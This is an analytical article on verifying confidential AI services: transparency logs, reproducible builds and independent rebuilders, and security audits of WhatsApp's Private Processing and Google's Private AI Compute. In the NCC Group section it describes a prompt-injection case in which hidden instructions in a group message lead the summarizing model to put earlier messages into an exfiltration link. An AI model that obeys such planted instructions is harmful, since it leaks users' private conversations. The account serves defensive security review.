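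This still appears to be unresolved. In a footnote to the October 2026 white paper, Meta describes the log as "a simple log maintained by a third party" rather than a Merkle tree. The white paper doesn't describe any chaining of epochs. For now, Cloudflare both keeps the log and provides the witness signature, so an outsider who wants protection against Cloudflare has to save the epochs and compare them with other people's copies.

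Meta now also describes in-app transparency reports, which could give users a record of what their phones accepted. Hess and colleagues had pointed out that such exports are difficult to use because, unless the epochs are linked, a user has to keep a history of every epoch her phone received and compare it with a complete outside copy.

Meta restricts access to its images more than Apple does. It releases its programs to "eligible researchers" and keeps the models and prompts private. Meta normally publishes an image at the time of release, but if the image contains a security fix that an outside supplier has asked it to keep confidential, it waits until the suppliers agree to disclosure, typically within 90 days. Hess and colleagues had asked for a fixed maximum delay, which "typically" does not guarantee. They had also proposed that an independent reviewer examine any embargoed changes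 and publicly attest to the result, so that at least one outsider would have seen the image before its release.

### Designs from Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's Signing Transparency service keeps a log of signed software releases. When a publisher submits a release, the service adds it to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt that clients can check. Microsoft runs the log software in a TEE, so outsiders can use attestation to check what software is running the log. This makes it harder for Microsoft's staff to secretly produce two histories of the log, but someone then has to vouch for the measurement of the log software.

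Google's Project Oak, an open source toolkit for attested services, uses a log outside the service. The developers sign a statement endorsing a binary for a limited period and enter it in Rekor, Sigstore's log. The client checks both the signature and the log entry. Meta uses part of Oak for another purpose. Its CVMs now start with a bootloader derived from Oak's firmware, according to Hess and colleagues.

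### Bad code that runs until somebody finds it

None of these logs stops a bad image from serving customers on its first day. Hess and colleagues assessed WhatsApp against a standard they call "eventual transparency", under which malicious code in a running image is not in itself a design flaw, as long as somebody is likely to discover it eventually. They objected that, in the version they first saw, a single Meta engineer could have hidden code so well that probably nobody would ever find it.

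The standard relies on deterrence. A company that expects to be in business for years has a strong reason not to log an image that will later be evidence against it. An employee who plans to sell the data and leave the country next month has much less to fear, and so does a company that is about to go bankrupt. Discovering the bad image also doesn't recover stolen data, so a customer whose passport number was stolen gains little from learning months later which image leaked it.

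The number of requests exposed in this way is roughly:

$$\text{exposed requests} = \text{requests per day} \times (\text{days until release} + \text{days until successful inspection})$$

The count starts when the bad image goes into service, and "release" means publication of the image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the booking agent handles 10,000 requests a day. The company publishes *B′* 90 days after putting it into service, and a researcher finds the extra lines 30 days later. By then the agent has handled 10,000 × 120 = 1.2 million requests with the bad code. If the company had published the image on the first day and the researcher had still taken 30 days, the number would have been 300,000.

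A careful thief would run *B′* for only part of the period. If the company replaces it with a clean image after one week, the thief collects the data from 70,000 requests, and researchers must be willing to examine an image that is no longer in use. Meta releases a new base image for its CVMs about once a week, so with a 90-day embargo about twelve newer images could be out before any outsider could open the first. Hess and colleagues therefore stressed the need for public tools that automatically collect, check and archive everything in the logs.

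The second term in the formula is also harder to shorten, because an operator can promise to publish within a fixed number of days but can't promise that anyone will inspect the release or recognise a back door in it. If nobody ever finds the back door, the exposure has no upper limit.

A cautious client could refuse every image until it has been public for, say, 30 days. A company that wanted to steal passport numbers would then have to show researchers its code a month before it could steal from this client. But the client would also have to wait 30 days for every urgent repair, while attackers could study the published fix and exploit the flaw in the version the client still accepted.

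## Independent rebuilders

Published source code helps a researcher only if the operator built the running image from it. A *rebuilder* tests this by building an image from the published source on its own machines and reporting whether its measurement matches the one the operator announced. If the booking company publishes clean source but runs an image built with a few extra lines of code, the rebuilder gets a different measurement.

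Even if the company is honest, the rebuilder will usually get a different digest unless the company has made its build *reproducible*. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the result bit for bit. Most software needs work before it builds this way. Levsen has done this work since 2014 for Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain.

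### From the source code to a signed result

Suppose the booking company releases a new version of its agent together with the source code, the build instructions and the measurement *m*. A rebuilder would go through these steps:

1. It downloads the exact version of the source that the company names, and every library the source needs. It checks each download against a *lockfile*, which lists the version and hash of every ingredient. Developers call this *pinning*.
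2. It sets up the same build environment, with the same compiler, system libraries and options.
3. It builds the image with the network switched off, so that nothing outside the lockfile can get in.
4. It computes the measurement that the chip would report for this image, using the same firmware and launch settings as the company.
5. It compares the result with *m*. If the company publishes its image, the rebuilder can also compare the two images byte by byte.
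6. It signs and publishes a statement that gives the version of the source, the environment, the measurement it obtained and the date.

Reproducing the build environment takes the most care. According to the Debian Wiki, somebody has to record the environment during the original build, and the rebuilder has to recreate it later. Debian's build machines write this record to a *.buildinfo* file. The rebuilder's software reads the file, installs the listed versions of the tools in a clean system and runs the build there.

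Even finding the right source can be difficult if the publisher hasn't named the exact version. *VCAligner*, by Yan Li and colleagues, compared 2,984 popular Python packages with their public repositories. Version labels seemed to lead to the right source for only 85 percent of the packages, according to the paper's abstract in the July 2026 report of Reproducible Builds (2026). The booking company can save its rebuilders this search by publishing the hash of the source version next to *m*.

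A rebuilder's signed statement is most useful if other people can repeat the rebuild. OSS Rebuild, Google's rebuild service for open source packages, publishes its build instructions with each result (Suozzo, 2025, *Introducing OSS Rebuild*), so anyone who doubts a result can run the same instructions on another machine.

### Small differences that change the digest

The first six entries on Levsen's slide of common causes are all timestamps. Many compilers can write the current date into a program, and archive formats store the time at which each file last changed. If the company builds its image on Tuesday and the rebuilder on Thursday, the two images differ even though they do the same thing. The usual solution is to use a fixed date taken from the source. Debian's developers agreed early on to use the date of the latest entry in a package's changelog, according to a history by Reproducible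 Builds.

Programs can also contain the name of the directory where somebody compiled them, because developers use it to trace errors. Compilers have an option that replaces this path with a neutral one. If a build script packs files in the order the disk lists them, the result may differ between disks. In a 2026 talk on OSS Rebuild, Suozzo added that a computer's language settings can change how it sorts files. He also warned that builds that adapt to the number of processor cores may give different results on a bigger machine.

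Unpinned packages are harder to fix afterwards. If the booking company's instructions are to install the newest version of a library, the rebuilder may get a version that didn't exist when the company built its image. Naming a version doesn't always prevent this. Suozzo showed build files that named one version of a library but caused the build to download a newer one. He also found a JavaScript package whose installation script fetched a ready-made program from GitHub. The program wouldn't have appeared in any list of the package's dependencies.

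A secret inside the image makes an outside rebuild impossible. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) describes two server products that generate a new certificate during every build and place it in the part of the program that the chip measures. Every build therefore has a different measurement, and not even the developers can reproduce an earlier one. They could have avoided this by starting the program without a certificate and supplying one after a successful attestation. The booking company should likewise keep its password for the airline's systems out of the image and load it later.

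Python is a particular problem for AI services because so much AI software uses it. For *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), Benedetti and colleagues built 4,000 packages from each of six programming ecosystems while varying the clock, the time zone, the file order and other conditions. All the packages for Rust and for JavaScript's npm came out identical, because the packaging tools write fixed values in place of dates, but only 12.2 percent of the Python packages did. In August, Cannon wrote in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (2026) that Python's main package index still has no defined way to do reproducible builds, though he thinks it could get one without extra work for the people who upload packages.

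An image can be reproducible even if one of its libraries isn't. The booking company can download the compiled library from the index and pin its hash, so that the rebuilder downloads the same bytes. The two images can then match, but the rebuilder has only copied the library and hasn't checked how its publisher compiled it.

The same applies to firmware. According to practical-coco.pages.dev's *Reproducibility*, most firmware from cloud providers is a black box today. Microsoft publishes the source of OpenHCL, a layer beneath the customer's operating system on Azure, but outsiders can't reproduce the builds Microsoft runs. Amazon offers firmware that anyone can rebuild. A rebuilder that has to use closed firmware can still compute *m*, but its statement should list the firmware as taken on trust.

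### What a match or a mismatch tells the customer

Let $B_r$ be the image that the rebuilder makes from the published source *S*:

$$B_r = \text{build}(S,\ \text{settings}), \qquad m_r = H(B_r)$$

If $m_r$ equals *m*, $B_r$ has the same measured bytes as any machine that reports *m*. The match therefore supports claim 2, that *m* belongs to a particular image, and claim 3, that this image comes from *S*. This holds even if the company never publishes its own copy of the image.

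A matching rebuild stops the booking company from publishing clean source while running an image made from something else, and the customer no longer has to trust GitHub's account of the build. A company that wants to steal passport numbers must now put the extra lines into the published source, or into one of the ready-made components, and hope that nobody notices. The match doesn't show that anybody has checked either place for such code. Levsen points out that insecure software is still insecure when it is built reproducibly.

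A mismatch is much weaker evidence of tampering than a match is of an untampered image. Wilde and colleagues managed to compile 25 TEE projects, and 15 still gave the wrong measurement after the researchers asked the developers for help. Suppose all 25 projects are honest, so an honest project fails to match 60 percent of the time. A tampered image will always fail to match. If a customer thought before the rebuild that one operator in 1,000 had tampered, a mismatch raises that estimate only to about 1.7 in 1,000.

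A mismatch is stronger evidence when honest builds nearly always match. In May 2026, 97.2 percent of the packages in the coming Debian release matched on ordinary PC and server processors. If honest AI services did equally well, a mismatch would raise the same customer's estimate of the chance that the service is dishonest from one in 1,000 to about 35 in 1,000. That would justify an investigation, though it still wouldn't be proof. A mismatch is more suspicious from a service that has matched at every release for two years than from one that has never matched.

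Whether a rebuilder can find the cause of a mismatch depends on what the operator publishes. If the operator publishes its image, a program such as *diffoscope* can unpack both images and show where they differ, and it is easy to tell a different date from a new function that sends data abroad. If the operator publishes only the digest *m*, the rebuilder knows that something differs but cannot work out the cause from the digest.

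Wilde and colleagues had similar trouble with Mystikos, a system for running Linux programs in a TEE. They recovered the original build path from the published program and rebuilt it under that path, but the measurement still did not match. They then found that the type of file system also changed the result. The developers never replied, and at least one other cause remained unknown.

### What makes a rebuilder independent

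A rebuilder's confirmation adds little assurance if the same person or fault can affect both its build and the booking company's. Most obviously, the two builds need separate machines. If both run on GitHub's servers, an intruder at GitHub could insert the same malicious code into both images. The digests would match, and both parties would sign without knowing about the tampering.

The machines also need separate administrators. An engineer with the passwords for both can alter both builds, even if the machines are in different countries. For the same reason, a company's own second build team isn't an independent rebuilder, though it may catch an intruder who broke into only one of the two systems.

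Financial independence is harder to achieve because somebody has to pay for the work, most likely the operator. A rebuilder that depends on the booking company's fees may be tempted to treat a mismatch as a harmless date problem and keep quiet. A contract that requires the rebuilder to publish every result, including failures, would help, but funding from customers or a foundation would help more.

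A paid rebuilder could also skip the build and sign whatever digest the company has announced, and the signed statement would not reveal it. The company could prevent this by releasing the source a day before the reference value and having the rebuilder publish its result in between.

Rebuilders would ideally use separate tools, but a rebuild has to match the operator's bytes, and two compilers rarely produce the same bytes from the same source. A rebuilder therefore usually needs the exact compiler version that the operator used. *On Binary Distribution Rebuilds* criticizes Debian's rebuild service for relying on old compiler binaries and questions whether anybody can rebuild those. If the compiler contains a back door, every rebuilder who uses it will reproduce the back door.

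Debian's release team lists in *Reproducible builds* the differences it expects between the original build machines and the rebuilders, including the time, the processor model and number of cores, the memory, the disk, the kernel version and the order of files. If a rebuilt package matches the original despite these differences, its contents probably weren't caused by a peculiarity of one machine, or by an intruder who controls only that machine.

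### Debian's rebuild service and Google's

Debian has the most complete public rebuild service of this kind. It runs on *rebuilderd*, which Reproducible Builds describes as a program that monitors a Linux distribution's official package collections and tries to rebuild whatever appears there. The service tries to repeat the original build as closely as it can, then compares the result with the package Debian distributes. An older Debian system instead deliberately varies the build conditions to find faults.

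In Levsen's May 2026 figures for forky, the next Debian release, 97.2 percent of packages matched on ordinary PC and server processors, and 512 source packages still had problems. For packages that work on any processor, *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) lists 23,371 successes and 414 failures. In the first large trial, in 2013, only 24 percent of 5,240 source packages matched, though that trial deliberately changed the time and the build path.

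The results were worse for security updates to the current stable release, where only 82.7 percent matched on the same kind of processor. The failures came from just 15 source packages, so one shouldn't read too much into the figure. But security updates are the packages an operator most needs to install quickly.

Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the collection for the next release if they can't be reproduced, and holds back new versions of packages that were reproducible but no longer are. Sibaud describes reproducibility as mandatory for entering or staying in that collection, but according to Levsen's slides, older packages that were never reproducible may stay for now, and the release team can grant exceptions.

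Levsen counts five or six rebuilderd installations for Debian and asks for more, "Because do you really want to put all your trust in me???" He lists comparing results through transparency logs as future work. Users can already install a small program that looks up which of their installed packages somebody has reproduced. On Levsen's example system, 60 of 2,268 packages had not been reproduced.

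Other projects run similar services on a smaller scale. OpenWrt, which makes software for internet routers, now has a public page with rebuilds of its packages and firmware images. Reproducible Builds reported in spring 2026 that Julien Malka and Arnout Engelen had built Lila, which collects rebuild results from many parties. Lila is for NixOS, a Linux distribution that pins its build inputs by hash.

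Google's OSS Rebuild rebuilds libraries that programmers download from public indexes. Google started it in July 2025 with Python, JavaScript and Rust packages, and Suozzo also mentioned Ruby and Debian in his 2026 talk. It works out build instructions largely automatically and needs no help from package maintainers. It covers only the most popular packages in each index, according to Google's *OSS Rebuild* page on GitHub. Google isn't an independent rebuilder of absl-py, one of the Python packages in Suozzo's examples, because the library is Google's own.

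OSS Rebuild also uses a looser test than Debian does. Before comparing two packages, it removes differences it considers harmless, such as the way an archive compresses its files. In *No Snake Oil*, Jens Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 popular Python releases and found that only 19.1 percent of OSS Rebuild's results matched the published packages byte for byte. Their own program, which ignores harmless differences, accepted 78.9 percent of the rebuilds in which the source files agreed.

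A looser comparison is reasonable for someone deciding whether to install a library, but a rebuilder of the booking company's whole image needs an exact match, because even a difference in an unimportant date changes the measurement. Google's results still help, because they give some assurance about the ready-made Python libraries that the rebuilder can only copy.

Debian and Google check software components that may be used in an AI service, but they don't rebuild the complete image of a running service. Apple hasn't released enough source code for outsiders to rebuild all of Private Cloud Compute, but outsiders could use Tinfoil's rebuilding instructions to check its service regularly. It is unclear whether anyone already does this for a live AI service, at Tinfoil or elsewhere.

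### An attempt to rebuild TEE software

A September 2026 study by Wilde and colleagues provides the best evidence of how many TEE operators make such a check possible. Its sample of 115 combined 95 projects from a public list of software for SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE, with 21 products from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces; one project was in both groups. An SGX TEE, or *enclave*, normally protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

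To check a build, an outsider needs the source code and a reference to compare the result with, either a published measurement or a finished program from which to compute one. Of the 115 deployments, 88 lacked the source, the reference or both. In 59 of those, the source was public but the reference was missing, so a customer could have built the program but not checked the result.

For the remaining 27, the researchers followed the public instructions for the latest release. They compiled 25 and failed with two because some of the ingredients were no longer available. Seven gave the right measurement straight away. The researchers then wrote to the developers of the other 20, and with their help reproduced three more. That makes ten of 115, or 8.7 percent. None of the ten was an academic project, so the researchers left the 31 academic projects out when they compared build systems:

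| Main build system | Projects | Reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nix, Bazel or Yocto | 7 | 3 (42.9%) |
| Ready-made Docker images | 9 | 2 (22.2%) |
| Dockerfiles | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Unspecified | 57 | 3 (5.3%) |

Nix, Bazel and Yocto are build tools that make it easy to fix the exact version of everything that goes into a build. Docker packages a program together with the system software it needs, and a Dockerfile contains the instructions for building such a package. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance if the build system made no difference (p = 0.012). But this doesn't prove that switching to Nix would make a project reproducible, because developers who already care about reproducibility are more likely to choose Nix. Also, a project that publishes no source can't be reproduced whatever tools it uses, and it probably ends up in the "unspecified" row.

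The type of TEE seemed to matter too, but less clearly. The researchers reproduced four of 14 non-academic projects on AMD's SEV-SNP, six of 65 on SGX and none of three on Intel's TDX. With such small groups, the difference could be chance (p = 0.099).

Secret Network was one of the failures. It is a blockchain that runs programs in SGX enclaves and promises to hide their data from outsiders. Its source code is public, but the developers sign the production enclave with a key they don't disclose, and they confirmed to the researchers that nobody else can reproduce the enclave. Anyone who reads the source still has to take the developers' word that the network runs it.

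The same developers did better with a later product that runs whole virtual machines. Wilde and colleagues followed its public instructions and got the right measurement on SEV-SNP. On TDX, the chip reports an initial measurement and four other values. The initial measurement and one other value matched, but three did not, and the developers didn't answer questions about them. A client that checks only the initial measurement would have accepted this rebuild despite the three mismatches.

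The researchers compiled the SGX version of Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which companies use to run shared applications, but got the wrong measurement because they didn't know which directory Microsoft's servers had built it in. When they asked, Microsoft told them. With that path, their build produced the right measurement. Later versions of CCF run on SEV-SNP and come with instructions for reproducing the build, which the researchers followed successfully without help.

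Wilde and colleagues also needed only public information to reproduce the measurement of the contact discovery service in Signal, the messaging app. The service finds out which people in a user's address book use Signal, and it runs in an SGX enclave so that Signal's staff can't read the address book. Of these three cases, it is the closest to the booking agent, because ordinary people's phones send it private data. It shows that a company can offer a rebuildable service to the general public, although Signal's enclave is a small program compared with a virtual machine that runs a language model.

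The study is a limited guide to AI services. Most of the projects use SGX, whereas AI serving code usually runs in CVMs, and none of the 27 projects the researchers tried to rebuild appears, judging by their names, to be a language model service. The researchers also compared their results with published values and did not request reports from live machines, so a successful rebuild does not show which release an operator was running that day.

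### Five or six weeks of one employee's time

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX projects to find out why so few builds are reproducible. Half of them work in universities, where an enclave is often only a prototype. One developer said that reproducibility was a major goal and that his team would not release a build without it. Eight said it had little or no priority. Some had never thought of reproducibility as getting the same binary from the same source. Only three described it that way, while seven took "reproducible" to mean that other people could repeat published results.

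The work of making builds reproducible seems manageable for a company that sells privacy. One interviewee's team had ignored reproducibility at first and later assigned a full-time employee to it. The employee needed five to six weeks to remove the dependence on build paths, add an automatic check and write a script that lets users repeat the build. The team that treats reproducibility as a major goal estimated that it takes 5 to 10 percent of its development effort over the years, including some full months spent on nothing else.

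In the study, four SEV-SNP projects matched without any help from their developers. This counts against the view of another interviewee, who thought the task hopeless for CVMs because they contain so much more software than an enclave. He is right, though, that a CVM has more components to reproduce. Developers said they often don't control the build servers or the libraries they use, and a single library that behaves differently can change the measurement of the whole image.

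The lack of demand may be the larger obstacle. The developer with the strict release rule said that new customers find reproducibility very important until they learn what checking it involves, after which many are content to see it ticked off on a checklist. Wilde and colleagues therefore advise customers to include reproducibility in their purchasing requirements.

### Customers who never rebuild anything

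Hardly any customer of the booking agent will rebuild its code before buying a plane ticket, but one competent rebuilder can do it for a million customers, because a rebuild gives the same result to everybody. Reproducibility can therefore matter to end users, although two of the interviewed developers thought it doesn't because users won't rebuild the code themselves. Wilde and colleagues also suggest that a few skilled users could check the source, rebuild it and publish the measurement for the rest.

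The client can check the rebuilder's signed statement automatically, just as it checks a log's proof of inclusion. If the statement is missing or contains a different measurement, the client doesn't send the passport number. The rebuilder now vouches for the code, so the customer has to trust it. A dishonest or hacked rebuilder could sign *m′* for an image that doesn't come from the published source.

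A rebuilder takes a greater risk by lying than an operator does by publishing a false digest of its own code. The rebuilder's signed statement lists the source version, the environment and the resulting digest, so anyone can repeat the build and show that the digest is wrong. The rebuilder can't easily blame the mismatch on a timestamp if everyone else who followed its instructions got the same digest as each other. Clients can make fraud harder by asking for matching statements from several rebuilders.

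All of this depends on somebody repeating the work now and then, preferably soon after the release. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app collection F-Droid had once reproduced. Of these, 83 percent still built, and 94 percent of those matched, so about 78 percent of the old results could be confirmed. Missing components caused most of the failed builds. Someone who wants to check in 2030 what the booking company ran in 2026 should therefore archive the source, libraries and tools now.

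Waiting for a rebuilder delays urgent repairs, much as a fixed waiting period for new images would. The rebuilder also needs the source of each security fix, which attackers could study if the company published it immediately. The company could give its rebuilders the source a few days before publishing it, if they promised to keep it secret, but other people could then check the result only after the source became public.

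### Two enclaves that rebuild each other

Sometimes the client is itself a program in a TEE. Suppose the booking agent exchanges passport data with an airline's agent, and each will talk only to the other's approved version. Writing each agent's measurement into the other's code doesn't work, because adding a measurement to a program changes that program's own measurement. The other program then needs an update, which changes its measurement in turn, and so on without end.

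Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, solves this by giving each program the means to rebuild the other from source. The theorem in the title, from the logician Stephen Kleene, states that for any computable behaviour there is a program that can use its own source code while carrying out that behaviour. A version for several programs allows each to use the source code of all the others:

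$$\varphi_{e_i}(x) = f_i(e_1, \ldots, e_k,\ x), \qquad 1 \le i \le k$$

Here $e_i$ is the source code of program *i*, $\varphi_{e_i}$ is what that program computes, and $f_i$ is the behaviour its developer wants, which may depend on the source of every program in the group. The theorem guarantees that suitable programs exist and shows how to construct them.

Each program carries the same template for the whole group, along with a short function that turns the template into the exact source of any member. A *quine*, a program that prints its own source code, uses the same technique. The booking agent can therefore reconstruct the airline agent's source without storing its digest. It then builds the airline agent's image, computes the measurement and compares it with the one in the airline's attestation report. The airline agent checks the booking agent in the same way.

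Imamura tested the design with two Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. Each rebuilt the other's image bit for bit and derived the three values to expect in the other's report. The build must be reproducible, because one stray timestamp would make the two enclaves reject each other. The rebuild took about 100 times as long as hashing the source, and Imamura expects the gap to widen for larger programs. A TEE could attest to a single build so that neither enclave has to rebuild the other's image, but both sides would then have to trust that TEE's maker.

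In the current version, changing one program changes all the others, so if the booking company fixed a bug, the airline would have to install a new image too. Imamura describes a method that would limit such updates to the programs that depend on the changed one.

The two enclaves can check each other without reference values from an outside party, but a customer with an ordinary laptop still needs an outside party to supply a trustworthy measurement of at least one of them. The customer also needs a reason to believe that the source in the template is harmless. If the booking company wrote the template for both programs, it could have put the same back door into each, and each would still pass the other's check.

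## Third-party source audits

An *auditor* reads the published source, tests the running system, or does both, and reports any faults. This work can support claim 4, that the source does what the booking company promised. A rebuilder can show that the company's image came from that source without reading it.

### From source code to a list of findings

If the booking company hires a security firm, the two first agree on the *scope*, the parts the firm will examine, and on a number of working days. The company hands over its source code, its design documents and access to test machines. They also agree on a *threat model*, a description of who might attack the service and what each attacker can already do. If the threat model lists only outside hackers, the auditors will look for ways in from the web and may never check whether the company's own developers could copy passport numbers.

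The auditors then read the code, run the programs and feed them malformed input. They write a *finding* for each fault, explaining where it is, how an attacker could use it, how severe the damage would be and how the company could repair it. The company chooses which faults to repair. The auditors then check the repairs in a *fix review* and mark each finding as resolved, partly resolved or unresolved.

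An audit's result supports claim 4 only for the source version the auditors had and the properties they examined. It doesn't support claim 3, because auditors usually get the source from the company, so the customer also needs a rebuilder.

An audit that finds no flaws also proves little by itself. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) warn in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* against treating their findings as a complete list of the system's flaws, because they had a deadline and relied partly on information from the client.

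### Trail of Bits' review of WhatsApp's Private Processing

The audit that found the faults in WhatsApp's log covered much more than the log. Six consultants from Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on Private Processing in February 2025: two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code of the app and the CVM images. They had full access to the source code and to deployed machines, and they tested altered hypervisors and altered startup disks. Their threat model included Meta employees with physical access to the servers and engineers who slip malicious code into Meta's repositories.

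They reported 28 findings. After two fix reviews in April and May, which took five engineer-days in all, the results by severity were:

| Outcome | High | Medium | Low | Informational | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolved | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly resolved | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

Several of the severe faults were in the code that checks attestation reports. The booking client sends a fresh nonce so that nobody can reuse an old report, but WhatsApp's app did not send one. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. The app also accepted the firmware version in the server's report without checking it against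 AMD's certificate, so a server with old, vulnerable firmware could have passed as up to date. Meta fixed both faults before launch.

Meta only partly resolved two severe findings. One is that outsiders can't fully reproduce the images. The other is that the app accepted reports from any suitable AMD processor, so an attacker who extracted the key from a processor bought elsewhere could have posed as Meta. Meta now publishes digests of its processors' certificates in a Cloudflare log. This helps outsiders notice if Meta uses a chip publicly known to be compromised, but they still can't confirm where a listed chip came from or whether anybody has tampered with it.

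On the main promise, Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could see users' data while the servers processed it or that Meta kept the data afterwards.

The auditors say they did not attempt physical tampering or review Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's log software, or the firmware and drivers from AMD and NVIDIA. They also did not thoroughly analyse the open source software that ran Meta's Llama language models. That software handles messages in readable form, so a fault in it could expose them directly.

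### Faults that leave the digest unchanged

Two of the severe findings show what an audit can add to a rebuild. In one, the CVM read a settings file at startup from a disk that the host machine supplied. An engineer with access to the host could have added a setting that made the CVM load an extra program with full privileges, and that program could have copied users' messages. The chip would still have reported the expected digest, because the settings file wasn't part of the measurement.

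In the other, a malicious hypervisor could have given the CVM false ACPI tables. These tables tell an operating system which devices a machine has, and they can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. A program in a false table could have read and changed the CVM's memory. The measurement didn't cover these tables either.

A rebuilder would have missed both faults, because the image itself was exactly the one that Meta had announced. If *x* is everything the image *B* reads after the chip has measured it, then:

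$$\text{behaviour} = B(x), \qquad m = H(B)$$

The rebuilder confirms *B*, but whoever controls *x* can still influence what the machine does. A developer can limit what *x* can do, or put a digest of *x* into the measured part of the image.

Meta restricted the settings file, so the CVM now accepts only a fixed list of settings, whose values can have at most 50 characters and contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. For the hardware tables, a new bootloader checks the table from the hypervisor against an expected digest. The launch measurement covers that digest, so it would change if Meta wanted the CVM to accept a different table. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to publish the tables too, since a digest doesn't show outsiders what a table does.

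Meta's language model files posed a related risk because their format can contain executable code as well as numbers. The log covered these files, so nobody could swap one unnoticed, but only partners under a confidentiality agreement could inspect them. A Meta engineer could have hidden code in a model file to send messages out. Meta has since moved to software that doesn't load this format.

Trail of Bits advises developers to measure everything a TEE loads or treat it as hostile, and expects other services to have similar flaws. Suppose the booking agent reads its list of airline websites from an ordinary disk after launch. Whoever controls the disk could add a website that collects passport numbers. Every rebuild would still match, and only someone who had traced the code to where it opens that file would see the problem.

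### A second audit of the same service

Meta also hired NCC Group, whose results appear in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025). Specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI spent 115 person-days on the service in the first half of 2025, nearly twice Trail of Bits' 12 engineer-weeks (60 working days). They mostly read source code, but also ran some tests in development environments, and judged the service against seven assurances that Meta specified.

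The auditors reported 21 findings, of which three were medium risk, 14 were low risk and four were informational. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk in four cases and had not yet finished its planned fix for one.

NCC Group's lack of high-severity findings doesn't show that the system it reviewed was safer. Its consultants examined the same settings file that Trail of Bits had rated as a severe fault. They noticed that someone could change network addresses and port numbers in the file without affecting the attestation report, and rated the risk as low. Trail of Bits found that someone could also use the file to make the CVM run a malicious program. A customer who read only NCC Group's report would have thought the problem was minor.

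NCC Group found problems that Trail of Bits did not list. The hypervisor could attach network interfaces to the CVM, which offered a way to send data out. Also, someone who joins a WhatsApp group late can't see earlier messages, but could post a message with hidden instructions for the model that writes the summaries. The model might then put earlier messages into a web link in another member's summary, and clicking the link would send those messages to the newcomer's server. Meta responded by making links in summaries unclickable.

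heise online's *Writing Help* adds the two lists together to get 49 vulnerabilities, but about seven problems appear on both, judging by their descriptions. Trail of Bits therefore reported about a third of the problems on NCC Group's list, and NCC Group reported about a quarter of those on Trail of Bits' list.

These fractions give a rough idea of how much a clean audit should reassure a customer. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that the source contains a back door, and *d* the chance that the auditor would find it. Then:

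$$P(\text{back door} \mid \text{auditor finds none}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If the customer initially estimates a 10 in 1,000 chance that the code has a back door, and the auditor would find a third of back doors (*d* = 1/3), a clean audit lowers the estimate to about 7 in 1,000. A second clean audit, by an independent firm that would find a quarter of back doors, lowers it to about 5 in 1,000.

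The two firms are probably better than this at finding ordinary faults, because their scopes and dates differed and each may have left out minor points that the other listed. But these faults were presumably mistakes that nobody had tried to hide. A developer who plants a back door will try to make it look harmless, so *d* could be lower for back doors, which worry the booking customer most.

NCC Group also says it did not consider in depth the risk of an insider adding code to the build process, or of back doors hidden in outside libraries. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users must still trust Meta to guard its signing keys, not to put malicious behaviour into the parts that aren't open source, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly.

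### Google's Private AI Compute

Like Apple's PCC, Google's Private AI Compute runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. NCC Group reviewed "selected aspects" of the system in 2025. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the programme: 21 on the architecture, 64 on particular components and 15 on the public summary. Google received the detailed reports privately. The scope excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform and the phone apps that use the service.

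The consultants name the exact version they read of one component, an open source library that sets up encrypted connections, so anybody can download the same code and check their work. The published faults in this library include ways for an attacker to exhaust a server's memory. In another component, which hides users' network addresses, the consultants found that the timing of requests might reveal who had sent them, though they thought this would be hard to exploit.

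For other checks, the consultants had to rely on Google. When a program crashes, it often saves the contents of its memory, which here could include private data. The consultants didn't have the permissions to check for this themselves, so they watched over a shared screen as Google's staff crashed three programs and showed that no memory files appeared. Google says only these three programs process users' raw data, but the consultants write that they could not feasibly confirm this.

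Overall, they judge that users are well protected against rogue employees, and that outsiders could get at the data only if Google "as a whole organization, decides to do so". The phone relies on a Google key service instead of checking the server's attestation report itself, and the key service relies on a central Google system to verify the report. Google could make that system approve a modified server.

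Anderson and colleagues regard Google's power to approve servers as unavoidable, because Google designs the chips that run the AI models and could build a leak into them. This is a good argument about the chips but a weaker one about the software. Google would need much longer to add a leak to a chip than to approve a modified server, so customers would still benefit if outsiders could see which servers Google approves. Google seems to agree in part, since it plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and the programs behind it.

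Google writes in its description of the service that an external auditor "has validated that our system design meets strict privacy and security guidelines". A reader could easily take this to mean that the auditor had ruled out misuse by Google, though Google calls the audit a first step and promises more ways to verify the system later.

### Auditors whom the operator pays

Meta and Google paid the auditors in all three cases, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. NCC Group has also reviewed another Google product, Confidential Space, at least twice. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Fastly and Cloudflare have contractual obligations to Meta but not to WhatsApp's users, so users have to rely on these companies' concern for their reputations. The same is true of an auditor that Meta hires.

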